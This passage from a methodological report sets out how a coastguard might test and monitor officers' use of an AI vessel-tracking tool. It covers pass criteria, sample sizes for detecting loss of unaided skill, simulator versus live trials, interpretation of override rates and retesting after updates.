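With only a few crews, random assignment could give one of them most of the hard watches. The NRC prefers to balance the scenarios deliberately, so that each crew gets a similar mix in a different order. A small pilot with other officers should come first to find faults in the test.

### Setting the criteria before the trial

Testers should write down what counts as a pass before they see any results. If they wait, a disappointing score can easily start to look acceptable.

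| What they test | Illustrative criterion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Officers identify which of two tracks the tool is more likely to get wrong in at least 80% of pairs | Expert judgement |
| Reliance | RAIR of at least 0.90 and RSR of at least 0.60 | Performance of the tool alone |
| Time to override | At least 95% of overrides finish within 40 seconds | Time available before launch |
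| Deliberation | On flagged vessels, launches fall by at least 30 percentage points when the other evidence changes from distress to safety | Expert judgement |
| Unaided performance | The trial rules out a loss of 5 points or more | Officers who never had the tool |

The last column draws on the NRC's list of bases for a criterion: a calculated requirement, a benchmark system, the record of many earlier systems, and expert judgement. The reliance thresholds, for example, use the tool's 90% accuracy as a benchmark. If officers' first answers were distributed as in the test of interface B, officers with a RAIR of 0.90 and an RSR of 0.60 would make about 91.5% of their decisions at sea correctly, slightly more than the tool. The figures based on expert judgement are easier to dispute, so the coastguard should record who chose them and why.

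The simulator trial can show whether the first four criteria are met. The fifth has to wait for the operational trial, because a loss of skill is unlikely to appear until officers have used the tool for months.

Other measures, such as workload ratings and records of which evidence the officers opened, can help explain a failure but are not used to decide whether the interface passes. The NRC calls these diagnostic measures. It expects the applicant to resolve any failure on a pass/fail measure before the design is accepted. It also wants a margin for error, since performance may vary more in a real plant than in a test.

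Combining the results into one score would undermine the criteria. Suppose the coastguard marked understanding, reliance, deliberation and unaided performance out of 100 and required an average of 80. An interface with marks of 95, 95, 40 and 90 would pass, although its officers hardly weighed the output. Their good understanding would not protect a yacht's crew if an officer approved a wrong output without checking it. Averaging within one measure can also hide new officers' low scores behind experienced officers' high ones.

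Requiring a pass on every criterion can also reject a good interface. If an interface had a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it would pass all five only 59% of the time. The coastguard therefore needs to test enough officers to make each result fairly certain. It should also decide in advance when a narrow failure justifies repeating the test with different officers.

### How many officers a test of skill loss needs

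Suppose that after six months, officers without the tool make 76% right decisions, and officers who have had it score 71% when it is switched off. The coastguard wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power). It also wants no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction if none exists. If every decision were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

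n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.76 × 0.24 + 0.71 × 0.29) ÷ (0.76 − 0.71)² ≈ 1,220

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% significance level and the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much individual decisions vary, and the last bracket is the difference to detect.

However, decisions by the same officer aren't independent, because a good officer tends to be right on many tracks. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation that comes from differences between officers. An ICC of 0.05 sounds small, but here it means that officers' true accuracy has a standard deviation of nearly 10 percentage points. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the number of decisions needed. If each officer judges 40 tracks:

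Design effect = 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.95

Each group then needs 1,220 × 2.95, or about 3,600 decisions. With 40 tracks per officer, that takes 90 officers per group, or 180 in total.

Giving each officer more tracks helps less than one might expect.

| Tracks per officer | Officers per group | Decisions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 119 | 2,380 |
| 40 | 90 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 73 | 7,300 |
| 200 | 67 | 13,400 |

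Even with unlimited tracks, the test would need about 61 officers per group, because extra tracks make the measurement of each officer more precise but don't make a small group more typical of the workforce. The number of officers needed also depends heavily on the ICC. With 40 tracks each, the test needs 55 officers per group if the ICC is 0.02 and 150 if it is 0.10. The coastguard should estimate the ICC from its own officers before choosing the trial's size.

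An ordinary usability test can't detect such a loss. It usually takes place in one session with the tool switched on, so it doesn't measure unaided performance and leaves no time for skill to fade. Adding an unaided test and a comparison group would not be enough, because a small fall in accuracy is visible only in the average of many decisions. With 15 officers per group and 40 tracks each, the test would have about a 21% chance of detecting the 5-point loss. The loss would have to be about 13 points for that chance to reach 80%.

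The double wedge trial of 200 officers described earlier has the same difficulty. In month 4 it compares 21 officers who have just stopped using the tool with 36 who never had it. With 40 tracks per officer, that comparison alone has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 5-point loss. Combining the months would improve that chance if the loss is similar in each.

A smaller coastguard could test every officer before introducing the tool and adjust the later scores for the earlier ones. If the differences between officers stayed the same over the six months, this could reduce the number of officers needed per group from 90 to about 50. The coastguard could also pool its officers with a neighbouring service, or accept that it can reliably detect only a larger loss. Detecting a fall from 76% to 66%, for example, would take 24 officers per group.

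To meet the criterion for unaided performance, the trial must rule out a loss of 5 points. Finding no significant loss is not enough, because a very small trial would often find none even if there was one. With 90 officers per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.4 points on either side of the observed loss, so the tool passes if that loss is less than about 1.6 points. A tool that causes no loss would pass about four times in five.

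The time officers would spend on testing is manageable. At two minutes a track, 40 tracks take 80 minutes, so testing 180 officers before and after the trial takes 480 hours. Building the simulator, preparing tracks with known outcomes and finding cover for the watches would probably cost more than the officers' time. If the coastguard has to randomise whole stations, the trial will also need more officers, because those at the same station tend to resemble each other.

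### Simulated or live tests

In a simulator, testers know what happened to every vessel, can show all officers the same tracks and can plant errors without endangering anyone. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing includes simulation for infrequent and dangerous conditions, which for the coastguard are the sinkings that officers most need to recognise.

Officers in a simulator know that someone is watching. The NRC notes that this can make participants try to excel, and that a test may leave out the conflict between safety and productivity that people face at work. An officer might check the chart more carefully than she would on a real night because she is being watched, or launch a lifeboat more readily because no volunteer crew has to get out of bed.

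Breast screening offers some evidence on how well test cases reflect real work. All UK readers must take part in PERFORMS, a quality-assurance scheme that twice a year gives them sets of 60 cases, more of them difficult than in normal screening. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, compared the test scores of 447 readers with three years of their real screening results. Readers who were good at both detecting cancers and avoiding needless recalls in real screening had significantly higher test scores than readers who were poor at both. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance and their associated performance*, cite a regional study that found a strong correlation between test and real cancer detection rates.

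This supports using stored cases to measure unaided skill, but a difference between groups doesn't show that a test can predict each person's performance. Mammograms also look much the same in a test as in a clinic, whereas stored tracks leave out the radio calls, interruptions and fatigue of a real watch. The coastguard should check its simulator by comparing officers' scores with their decisions on real watches where the outcome is known.

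Live watches are better for finding out how officers fit the tool into their work, such as whether they still open the chart after three months or ask a colleague to clear the flags. They are poorly suited to measuring rare errors, and planting false flags during them could send the only lifeboat away from a real emergency.

### When withholding the tool could cost lives

In the test of interface B, officers' expected accuracy at sea was 74% without the tool and 88% with it. After that result, it would be hard to justify withholding the tool from half of the stations only to measure their staff's skill.

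Installing the tool at stations in random order avoids much of the problem. If technicians need a year to equip every station, some officers will be without the tool for six months anyway, and a random order is at least as fair as any other. It also gives the coastguard its comparison group. All the unaided tests can take place in the simulator.

If an officer has to work live without the tool, the tool can run in the background and alert a supervisor if she hasn't responded to a likely emergency within a set time. This protects the people at sea, but she may try less hard if she knows about it. Hiding it from her would be difficult in a small watch room and would damage trust once she found out. It is better to tell her and rely on the simulator for the measurement.

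Before the trial begins, the coastguard should name someone outside the design team who can stop it, and write down the conditions for stopping it. These should cover both groups, since an officer without the tool might miss a sinking that the tool detected, and an officer with it might ignore a distress call because no flag appeared. Officers should also know in advance what will happen to their scores. If a low unaided score could end a career, people will avoid the test or cheat. The coastguard could promise that a low score will lead to training instead of discipline.

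Never testing without the tool is risky too, because the coastguard would then discover any loss of skill only during an outage.

### Monitoring the tool in service

Before a station receives the tool, its officers should take an unaided test, because nobody can reconstruct a baseline afterwards. Later sessions can follow PERFORMS, with officers working through 60 stored tracks twice a year without the tool. At two minutes a track, each officer would spend four hours a year on these sessions.

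One officer's result cannot reliably show a small decline. An officer whose true accuracy is 76% will usually score between 65% and 87% on 60 tracks by chance. The average of 180 officers is uncertain by less than 2 points, so the coastguard can follow the trend for the whole service and look at individuals only when their scores are very low or keep falling. The sets must be equally difficult, which testers can check by including some of the same tracks in each set and giving them to different officers.

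The coastguard can best measure the tool's effect during the staggered installation, while stations without the tool can serve as a comparison group. Once every station has it, monitoring can mainly detect that something has changed.

Such a scheme can be used for training as well as scoring. In October 2021, when needless recalls were increasing, the organisers of PERFORMS offered an optional set of cases meant to help readers recognise features that don't need further investigation. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) reports that 409 readers took the set, and 317 of them also completed the ordinary rounds before and after it. Those 317 had a significantly lower recall rate in the later round. Since this is a before-and-after comparison, easier cases in the later round could account for some of the improvement.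 A coastguard with too many needless launches could try a similar set of false emergencies, but it should first give the set to a random half of its officers and check that they don't start to miss real emergencies.

The NRC wants enough evidence to be reasonably confident that staff have kept the skills they trained for, but it doesn't expect plants to repeat the full validation periodically. It suggests using the simulator during regular training to detect a decline before it affects safety. When performance falls, the plant should find the specific cause. For the coastguard, regular training sessions are also the right place to introduce deliberate errors into the tool's output. A session can measure unaided skill in one part and reliance on the tool in another.

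Override rates are easy to collect from live watches but hard to interpret. Suppose officers using interface A overrode 80 of every 1,000 outputs last year and 45 this year.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Last year | This year, if the tool improved | This year, if officers relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Errors officers caught | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Good outputs they overrode | 20 | 15 | 15 |
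| Total overrides | 80 | 45 | 45 |
| Errors that got through | 40 | 20 | 70 |

The override rate is the same in the last two columns, but more than three times as many errors get through in the final column. To find out which case applies, the coastguard has to investigate a random sample of the outputs that officers accepted, including vessels the tool didn't flag. A target for the override rate would do harm, because officers could meet it by overriding good outputs or accepting bad ones.

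### Retesting after an update

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, that confidence in an AI system must depend on continuing work to maintain it. They call for tests at regular intervals or after particular events, because both the AI and the conditions in which people use it can change. The coastguard's twice-yearly sessions are its regular tests. It also needs a list of the events that trigger a retest and what each retest should include.

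| Change | Illustrative retest |
|---|---|
| New wording or colours | A prototype session with officers who use the current version |
| New model behind the same screen | Understanding and reliance, on tracks where the two versions differ |
| New tasks, shorter deadlines or fewer staff | The full simulator trial |
| A large gain in the tool's accuracy | An earlier test of unaided performance |
| New traffic or weather patterns | The tool's accuracy first, then officers' boundary awareness |

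The NRC similarly matches the test to the change. It reviews validation for modifications that may alter people's tasks, make them more demanding or affect other controls in ways that worsen performance. It may not require validation for a minor change that should have little effect on workload or errors. However, an update to an AI tool is not necessarily minor just because the screen stays the same.

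Retests should include officers who know the old version well. The NRC warns that habits from an old interface can interfere with the use of a new one, a problem called negative transfer. Tests with only recruits would miss this problem because recruits have no such habits.

The same stored cases can test both the officers and the tool. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes an AI reading 600 PERFORMS cases that UK readers had judged between 2012 and 2023. The coastguard could likewise run every new version of the tool on the tracks from its unaided sessions to see where the tool has become better or worse than the officers, but it would have to keep those tracks from the developers.

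If an update fails its retest, the coastguard needs to be able to restore the earlier version. The Department of Defense manual calls for timely detection of changes in the data that the AI receives, and for a means of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode when problems occur. But officers who have spent a month adapting to the new version may misjudge the old one when they go back to it. The coastguard should therefore tell them about the switch before their next watch and remind them which vessels the old version gets wrong.
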